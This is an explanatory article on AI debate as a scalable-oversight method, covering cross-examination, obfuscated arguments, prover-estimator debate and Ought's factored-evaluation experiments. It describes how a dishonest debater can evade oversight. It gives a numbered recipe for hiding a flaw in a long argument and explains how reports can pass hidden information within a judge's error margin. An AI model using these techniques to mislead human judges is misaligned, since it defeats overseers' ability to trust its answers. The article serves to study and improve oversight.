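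### A computation nobody can write down

The team also had a theoretical reason to think that cross-examination would help. Their argument involves a computer program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses so much memory that describing its contents at any one step would take longer than the whole debate. The dishonest debater says that the program starts in state A, is in state B halfway through and ends in state C, but the claim about C is false. If he could describe B in full, the honest debater would know which half contained an error and could challenge it. They would then keep halving the disputed stretch until only one step was left.

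But he can describe B only vaguely. This does little harm in the first round, because the halfway state that follows from A differs in at least one bit from the one that would lead to C, and she can ask him for that bit. If his answer fits A, the error is in the second half, and if it fits C, the error is in the first.

Two moves later, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. An enormous number of readings of the middle may fit some reading of the start, and an enormous number may fit some reading of the end, even though none fits both. She can no longer find the error with a manageable number of questions.

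With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of her opponent from the start of the debate for the value of any bit of memory at any step. The copies don't know which part of the computation is now in dispute. If they answer consistently, it is as if he had written out the whole computation in advance, although nobody has to read it. She can trace the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If he sticks to the copies' values, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If he changes a bit to make the step look right, she can ask the copies about that bit and show the judge the contradiction.

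Cross-examination extends what debate can achieve in theory. Without it, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program could work out who should win any debate by searching through all the possible moves while storing only one transcript at a time. Copies let the result depend on something much larger than the transcript, which extends debate to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. One such problem is deciding whether a huge set of logical conditions, generated by a short program, can all hold at once. A debater who claims that the conditions can all hold must commit to a value for every variable, but the judge needs to see only the values in one disputed condition.

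The July 2020 post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* compared the complexity classes that several oversight methods had been proven to reach. Debate with cross-examination ranked above plain debate and most of the others. The companion post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, defines a method as reaching a class if the judge has some strategy under which a perfectly trained system always answers problems in that class correctly. The judge may still be unable to check any of the answers.

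A commenter on the companion post objected that nobody can build a machine that plays perfectly on problems this hard, so arguments about perfect play don't show that real trained systems would be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and that he trusts learning algorithms more when they have similar idealised guarantees. Barnes largely agreed with the objection when it came up on AXRP. By the December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano thought debaters limited to polynomial time could establish only conclusions in MA, roughly the class of problems with short proofs that a judge can check using random choices.

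Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) also use "cross-examination" for a different kind of debate, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. This version involves no earlier copies or erased memories, so it doesn't protect against a debater who changes what his words mean.

### Substitutes for copying people

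People can't be copied or made to forget recent rounds, so the OpenAI team looked for rules that would give human debaters the same incentives.

One set of rules is called good-faith backtracking. Suppose the honest debater asks what her opponent meant in round 2, and his answer isn't what she expected. The players go back to round 2, where he confirms how he will answer, and they replay the debate from there, with her free to make different moves. If a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both players could predict every answer they wanted to use, so in effect they had committed to those answers in advance.

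The rules depend on cooperation, because a player who expected to lose could keep backtracking forever. The players also have to talk enough to learn roughly what the other knows, or they would keep surprising each other. Barnes and colleagues thought it was fine to assume good faith because they believed they already had a mechanism that would give AI systems the right incentives, and only needed a way for people to simulate it. That makes backtracking a reasonable way to study how debates go once meanings are fixed, but it can't show whether a determined cheat would get around cross-examination, because the players have agreed to cooperate.

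The other proposal uses teams of two and needs less trust. Alice and Bob debate while their partners, Anna and Ben, wait outside. Alice and Bob can write any number of notes about what they mean, which both can read but the judge can't. Suppose that in round 5 Alice asks Bob about something he wrote in round 2, suspects he has adjusted his answer to suit what happened in between, and challenges it. Ben reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. Anna then reads the whole debate so far and both answers, and guesses which one is Ben's. If she is right, her team wins. The two answers should look much alike if Bob was honest about what he meant, so Anna would have to guess at random. If he changed his meaning, Ben's answer will often differ in a way she can predict.

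The team had not tried this version. It reported that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but again gave no win rates. In 2021, Barnes told AXRP that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with, and that she thought the rule changes had fixed the ambiguity problem.

### Objections to the team version

Readers of the writeup soon found ways to abuse the team version. Anna has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly when Bob has done nothing wrong. A team with a 20 percent chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise its chances to 50 percent by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess lost it the debate. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

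Challenges also leak information. Anna can read the debate, so Alice could make a challenge just to tell her which of two conflicting answers the team now needs. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from using it.

A reader suggested limiting challenges to yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning outright if Bob and Ben gave different answers. Anna would then have nothing to guess. But the same reader noted that Alice could ask an abstruse, irrelevant question on which two honest people might disagree, such as a harder version of the one about a tree falling in an empty forest. Another reader pointed out that Bob and Ben could agree to say "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one of them would prevent this, unless they could tell which version they had. The first reader added that Alice also uses the answers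 in her argument, so she could word a question so that "yes" would help her. A simple comparison of answers would also miss things Anna can notice, such as that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing, or subtler kinds of evasion.

Ben might also foresee how the debate would go and give the answer that Bob would later need. The reader who raised this problem suggested that Alice should question Bob directly as soon as she suspected an ambiguity, even if she had to abandon her current line of attack. The debate would take longer, but it wouldn't depend on Ben being unable to predict what happened after round 2.

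### Doubts about AI debaters

The theoretical argument assumes that the honest debater knows how her opponent's copies will answer, since both debaters are copies of the same model. A reader doubted this, arguing that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Barnes answered on AXRP that the debaters would share activations, meaning the model's internal calculations during the debate, as well as the model itself. The honest debater could then see what the other was planning to say. Sharing activations is a much stronger requirement than using the same model twice.

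Barnes and colleagues themselves raised a problem with cross-examination, for which they offered no solution. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to his opponent but consistent with his own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are identical and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Teammates can't coordinate in secret. If they use a fixed rule, the other team can work it out and beat them. If each chooses at random, they match only a third of the time. The researchers thought that the formal version of cross-examination had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides used, at least one side would want to switch, and that training might therefore be unstable. An honest debater has less need to be unpredictable, but training may have to begin with debaters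 who aren't honest yet.

Cross-examination also doesn't settle what the original question means. Two debaters asked whether viruses are alive could define their terms consistently and still have no right answer to find. In the comments on the writeup, one team member was fairly comfortable letting copies define questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure about the question that starts it. The meaning of that first question has to come from the person who asked it, who may not have thought about the distinction the answer depends on.

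Debaters can choose to convey extra information even if every claim has a fixed meaning and is accurate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination in which one debater repeatedly reports probabilities and the other can dispute them. The judge faults a report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. Within that margin, the debater can shift each report up or down to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the verdict. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for persistent errors across several rounds, which limits how much the debater can pass on this way but gives the judge more to check.

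*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists debate with cross-examination among several methods that are all insufficient in some way. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design, avoids obfuscated arguments but gives up counterarguments. One of the agenda's open problems is whether researchers can restore counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that advantage.

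## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Fixed meanings and strict rounds help the honest debater only if she knows which claim to dispute. In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes played both sides of a practice debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure the opposing argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

### The Bernoulli debate

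Barnes and her colleagues write that she believed at the time that both pipes must squirt equally far if no energy is lost to friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, if it stays at the same height. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes, so water from that pipe should squirt farther. The principle assumes no energy loss, so friction couldn't explain the difference. There had to be a mistake somewhere, but Barnes believed every step.

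A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. The team didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other.

The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could exploit any argument that was too long or confusing for both players. The team illustrated this with a counting problem. Suppose both debaters know how many numbers in a large range have some property, but can otherwise count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate the rest. The dishonest debater claims eight too many. He splits the range in half and spreads the surplus evenly, so that his estimate for each half is about four too high, which is well within the error of the honest debater's own estimates. She has to guess which half to dispute. With further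 halvings, the surplus shrinks to about two, then to one, and after that most branches contain no error. If she needs ten halvings before she can count exactly, only about eight of the 1,024 short ranges contain an error, so she will reach one of them less than 1 percent of the time.

By December 2020 the team saw such arguments as the main obstacle to debate. Barnes and Christiano credited Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general worry years before. They added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose, and that the result is hard to tell from honest play. Barnes told AXRP that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the opponent brought up all the relevant criticisms. An opponent who knows that the answer is wrong, but can't find the error, will miss the criticism that matters.

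### A recipe for hiding a flaw

An obfuscated argument fails because of a few faulty steps, but it is too long for anyone to come across them by sampling. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, yet the honest one can only say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano described roughly this way to build one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
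2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it is substantial enough to support your answer if people assume it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the claims you now have to defend, many times over.

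At each step, the dishonest debater may get lucky and end up defending a true claim. If he doesn't, he gains another false assumption to argue from, and with enough of these he can easily defend a false conclusion.

The version in formal logic shows how the flaw gets lost. By convention in logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false root claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater supports F with two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, so at least one of them is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A debater who knows that F is false, but not whether A is true, can't tell which subclaim to dispute.

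He then defends both subclaims in the same way. To support A, he takes another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". To support "if A, then F", he does the same with a third statement, C. The tree now has four leaves, and exactly one of them is false:

| The facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
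| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

If A, B and C are independent coin flips as far as the debaters know, each row has a probability of one in four. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false, so a debater who guesses at every level reaches it with probability 2⁻ᵈ at depth *d*. That is 25 percent at depth 2, about 3 percent at depth 5 and about 0.1 percent at depth 10. In the formula given earlier for what a judge learns from a sound leaf, *c* is now 2⁻ᵈ. At depth 5, a judge who starts at even odds and sees a sound leaf should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50 to 49.2 percent.

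A judge would find these leaves bizarre, since nobody argues for A by claiming "if (if B, then A), then A". Such trees provably exist at any depth, but the evidence on whether people can build ones that pass for normal arguments comes from the physics debates.

### Why honest arguments can look the same

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest trees for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the mistakes without examining every claim, and at the early branch points it was unclear which half of the tree contained the error. A reader noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had spread her doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, giving the same probabilities she would have given if she had known only that the conclusion was false.

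Honest arguments about the same kind of problem also turned out long and fragile, so a rule against long, fragile arguments would exclude them too. Barnes and Christiano showed partial honest trees that had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater at these leaves, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

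This demand comes from the scoring rule. Suppose "about 100 percent" means 99.9 percent. With logarithmic scores, the honest debater's 99.9 beats her opponent's 96 on average only if the leaf has more than about a 98.9 percent chance of being true. A layperson with a few minutes to think can rarely be that sure of an unfamiliar claim about physics. In another honest tree, on a question about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided one particular node, and she would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

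Experts use shortcuts and instincts that a judge has no reason to trust. To persuade the judge, the honest debater has to justify each shortcut or replace it with a longer argument that she never needed herself. Her argument can therefore differ from the reasoning that led her to the answer, so such a difference doesn't show that an argument is obfuscated.

The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a complicated argument and says it is very unlikely to contain a flaw. The other says there is probably a flaw somewhere but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

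The honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that her opponent could have found a flaw in her argument if there were one. Sometimes this isn't true, and sometimes she doesn't know whether it is. Even when she knows, it may be only from having seen many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument. A reader suggested that she start a debate about whether the opposing argument looks obfuscated, but this runs into the same difficulty. Her best reason may be that, after many physics problems, one approach feels clean and the other feels likely to get messy. The dishonest debater can claim to have the same kind of feeling in her own favor.

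### The factoring example and its limits

Barnes and Christiano also illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that was far too large for anyone to factor in 2020. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Some tests can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know the answer is yes.

The honest debater says that a primality test has found the number composite. She supports this with a lemma and a proof that, if the lemma is true, the test is always right about composites. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and that there are none above it. He chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factors are equally likely to be above or below it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could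 reliably tell which, at this level and every level below, she could factor the number.

Her opponent can reply to her argument in the same way, saying that he doesn't know whether the lemma or the proof is wrong, but that one of them must be, since his own argument is good. If the debate goes on, it reaches a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments are so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. A failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for her proof but little evidence for the dishonest debater's claims. One reader also asked why the judge couldn't check the whole honest argument, since it is short. The example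 shows that two debaters can know an argument is false and still be unable to find the false step, but it gives little evidence that judges can't tell such arguments from honest ones. For that claim, Barnes and Christiano pointed to their physics trees and to incorrect proofs that mathematicians had believed for years.

### What debate can still establish

The original hope was that debaters could show an enormous argument to be trustworthy by examining a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano came to think that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if the debaters could find its flaws by picking branches at random. Random picking works if the argument is small enough or if it is robust, meaning that it holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

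If the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE, or from NEXP with cross-examination, to MA, the class of problems with short, checkable proofs. The debaters can then establish only conclusions whose supporting arguments they could have checked themselves. These arguments may still be far too long for a person to read, so debate could still help the judge a great deal. But they may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI system.

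This leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson with the same confidence, in a reasonable time and in steps the layperson can verify. An expert's concepts make her reasoning compact. She may trust them because they have worked before, and no argument from simpler principles would capture that experience. An AI system that has learned its own rich concepts could be in the same position.

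### How much the physics debates show

The evidence comes from a small team's work on a few physics questions. Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them. They did not report how many debates depended on such an argument or how long anyone searched for the flaw. They also found the tactic in free-text debates, but it was less clear how much it helped there because dishonest debaters could already use ambiguity and evasion.

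A reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes answered, "Not systematically," and said she would be excited to see such experiments. She added that AI systems might be capable of this strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it. So if outside experts did find the flaws, that would weaken the evidence from the physics debates, but AI debaters might still do better.

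Barnes returned to these doubts in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She found it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics. Perhaps they could have built arguments from several independent lines of evidence, so that one hidden mistake would have mattered less.

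Later experiments have done little to settle the matter. Irving wrote in the same discussion that scalable oversight experiments since the original report had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". If he is right, the absence of obfuscated arguments from later studies is weak evidence that they are rare. Barnes wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard such as getting the correct answer very reliably. A study that looks for a statistically significant gain over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

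### Writing out the whole argument

One reader of the 2020 report proposed that each debater first write a full argument in language the judge can understand. During the debate, either could quote short passages from the other's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and her opponent would have to answer with the sentences that support the challenged statement. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, so it doesn't go beyond the complexity class MA.

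Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 design by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, turns much the same idea into a theorem. The debaters write out a whole computation and dispute one step of it. An honest debater needs to do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent does far more.

A follow-up post from 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this may not be enough. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge, while the version that people can judge is too long to write. If the system takes 1,000 steps and each unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the first debater would write out the 1,000 steps, the challenger would pick one, and the first debater would unpack only that one, for a total of 2,000. But the first debater can fill the transcript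 with answers to questions that neither side can answer, with exactly one answer wrong. The challenger then has to check them all, so recursion no longer saves any work.

The same post explores a way to expose such bluffing. The challenger gives a fresh copy of the first debater a similar problem whose answer the challenger secretly knows. In the factoring case, the challenger can multiply two large primes and ask about the product. If the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, the challenger can produce the factor and win. The method works only if the challenger can make problems with known answers and the copy can't tell them from the real ones.

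This is impossible for some problems. Solving a proof-of-work puzzle means searching for an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a required kind of output, and making such a puzzle with a known solution can be as hard as solving it. A reader also pointed out that the copy could just answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the debater only if one could show that the two problems were equally difficult, and that nobody yet knew how to formalise this in a useful way.

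Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in recognisable circumstances, since whoever builds one has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. Someone replied that weak forms are common. For example, a debater who is asked for the best solution to a problem may offer the best one found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. The challenger can often win such a debate by putting in more effort. Factoring is harder because the gap between knowing nothing and having a factor is so wide.

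### Stating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One debater, the prover Alice, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In each round, she earns points if Bob's new estimates disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

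Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose one and would have been right one time in ten. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and fits his view that the claim Alice split is false. If Alice says that 90 percent is too low for some subclaim, and the judge then decides whether it is true, she gains 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing.

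An honest Alice can still win. If Bob understates a true claim, he eventually has to contradict his earlier estimates, or the judge contradicts him. Each round counts for more than the one before, so Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

This works only if Alice's argument isn't too sensitive to errors in single subclaims. Otherwise, Bob could lie about the main claim and justify the lie with estimates that are each only slightly wrong. This requirement is called stability, and ρ measures it. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the answer to the claim they support can change with a probability of at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because if each has a 10 percent chance of error, it can be certain that one of them is wrong. If a claim needs only a majority of its subclaims and two thirds of them are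 true, ρ is 4, however many there are.

The theorem has two parts:

- **If Alice is honest:** she can guarantee herself an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate of depth *d*, as long as her argument is stable and she can answer all the questions it raises. This holds for the large majority of questions on which both conditions are met.
- **If Alice is dishonest:** for any strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average score close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her argument is unstable and full of questions nobody can answer.

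A delicate argument therefore loses even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, because they don't see how the protocol could tell true delicate arguments from false ones.

The second part is also weaker than it may seem. Bob's effort is modest compared with Alice's only if each claim has few subclaims. The proven bound on his effort includes the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 16,000 for four subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by using a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires knowing the true answers. It doesn't show whether training would find such a Bob. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

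These results are about algorithms and treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers any question and whose answers count as the truth. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people consistently rated unpleasant claims as improbable. Irving replied that such biases can break the argument for safety before the debate rules matter, and that researchers may be able to design protocols that withstand some of them.

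The proof also requires Alice and Bob to know the same things. In the example above, if Alice knew where the flaw was, she could avoid it and gain 0.1 points every time. Irving thought this shouldn't happen if the two are similar models and Bob can attend to Alice's thoughts, but could if Alice is stronger. Human experts can't read each other's thoughts, so an experiment with people would have to deal with dishonest debaters who recognise flaws they planted themselves.

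### How much the new protocol settles

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report. Irving agreed with her general assessment.

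Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, expected most people who knew of the problem to see the result as a significant advance. They might not have realised that obfuscation only has to stop some true answers from winning and doesn't have to let false ones win. The two positions are compatible, because the protocol makes debate safer to use on arguments nobody can fully check but doesn't recover the honest physics arguments that looked like obfuscated ones, if those depended on every step.

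A lot therefore depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, since one wrong step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check those parts. They expect stable arguments to be more common in empirical science and legal reasoning, where conclusions often draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed in 2025 that independent pieces of evidence could supply the stability, but they asked whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that a prover could exploit this by passing off related evidence as independent. Its author doesn't work on debate and said no specialist had checked the argument.

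The 2025 version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the description above follows their July 2026 revision.

Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments are available. Debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence there.

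### Checking how fragile an argument is

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim he picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

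In their example, a claim rests on most of the papers in a field. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one false report would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

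Bob catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ over *d* levels. If ρ is 4, that is one in 16 at depth 2 and one in 1,024 at depth 5. To catch a false claim with 95 percent probability, Bob would need about 47 debates at depth 2 and about 3,070 at depth 5. A tree with five levels and 99 subclaims per claim has 9.5 billion leaves, so 3,070 debates is very few by comparison, but it is still a lot of work for human judges. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does.

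Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the leaves all pose different questions, reliably checking the argument takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. This applies to the formal-logic tree, where each claim needs both of its subclaims. There ρ is 2, so the new protocol catches the flaw with probability 2⁻ᵈ, the same as blind guessing. Further progress on such arguments would require using more than the judge's answers, or drawing on Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Neither this theorem nor the earlier one involved a test with people.

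### A trial with language models

Prover-estimator debate has had at least one practical trial, though without human debaters or judges. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. They mostly used a model with one billion parameters, but also tried models with three and eight billion. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking each leaf several times and taking the majority vote.

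The estimator was trained to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts and was updated every round. The prover was updated every fifth round and rewarded for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Neither clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover received mostly negative rewards and hardly changed its behaviour. The largest model showed no stable progress after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

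A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim properly, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it could see the whole passage. A debate this incoherent can't test whether a prover can hide a flaw in a coherent argument.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, not only to scale. But they also list the small models, limited computing power and shallow trees among the likely causes, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. They did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results don't refute the protocol. They propose getting the judge's verdicts, the subclaims and the estimator working before testing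 deep trees with hidden flaws.

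## Judging each step without seeing the rest

In factored evaluation, different people judge every step in isolation, so nobody has to guess which branch contains the flaw. This works as long as whoever gets the bad step notices that it is bad.

Ought ran the main experiment of this kind and published it in January 2020. The experiment used very small trees because earlier attempts with larger ones had become unmanageable.

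### Trees that didn't finish

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the earlier set-up. A judge had to decide which of two experts had given the honest answer to a question, such as what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. The experts could lie about anything except quotes and where they appeared in the text. Each question went to a new judge, who also chose between an honest and a dishonest answer under the same limits. This continued until a judge decided without asking any questions.

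One tree ran for more than two months without producing an answer to the original question. By then 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Ought responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts explored a single path and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. The variant allowed the game to finish but again required choosing a path.

Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the tricks they found were useful only in this game. Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question or a text, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and combine their answers. In October 2019, it said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

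### The film-review trees

For the 2020 experiment, Ought had experts build each tree in advance. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this judgment served as the correct answer. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims and with quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the whole review, chose rebuttal quotes to undermine each step, for example by showing that a supporting quote was out of context.

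Each claim came in three versions:

- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
- **Depth 1:** the root claim, quotes that support it and quotes that rebut it.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, its subclaims, quotes that support each subclaim, and rebuttal quotes.

In the depth-2 version, some judges saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated from 0 to 100 percent how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Other judges saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. A tree with three subclaims has four steps, close to the average of 4.2.

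The experts built 51 trees. Ought analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Steps at depths 1 and 2 had an average of about seven judges each, and each judge wrote a short explanation.

### One bad step sinks the tree

Ought counted a root claim as true only if the judges accepted every step in its tree. This *weakest-link rule* required choosing a percentile and a threshold. The percentile turns several judges' estimates for a step into one number. If four judges give 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 and the median is 25, so a lower percentile gives more weight to the sceptics. The resulting number has to exceed the threshold for the step to be accepted. If the four steps of a tree score 80, 75, 70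 and 45 and the threshold is 50, the tree fails because of its last step, although the average is 67.5.

Rating an argument by its weakest step suits arguments that need every step. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining evaluation results, points out that such a chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable part, and treats the minimum as the most cautious of a family of averages. But the minimum can still be too generous. If four steps each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the minimum is 80 percent, but all four are right only 41 percent of the time.

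The rule's main drawback is that it can reject true claims. If judges reject a valid step with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, a valid tree with *n* steps passes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 10 percent, a valid 4-step tree passes about 66 percent of the time and a valid 20-step tree about 12 percent. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would one day handle a wider range of claims than depth-2 trees. With three subclaims under every claim, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps, and at the same error rate a valid tree would pass about three times in a million. For 90 percent of valid depth-5 trees to pass, judges could reject only about one valid step in 1,150.

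Longer trees also reject more false claims, but that alone doesn't make the accepted claims more likely to be true. Suppose judges accept each sound step 90 percent of the time and overlook a bad step half the time. A false claim whose tree contains one bad step then passes 36 percent of the time with 4 steps and 7 percent with 20. The pass rate for true claims falls by the same proportion, so if half of all claims are true, about 64 percent of accepted claims are true at either length. Adding steps helps only if splitting the argument makes each step easier to judge.

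Using several judges per step can help a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. When five judges each have a 10 percent chance of rejecting a valid step, a majority will reject it less than 1 percent of the time, and the 20-step tree passes about 84 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. If the wording of a step misleads most judges in the same way, adding more judges won't fix it.

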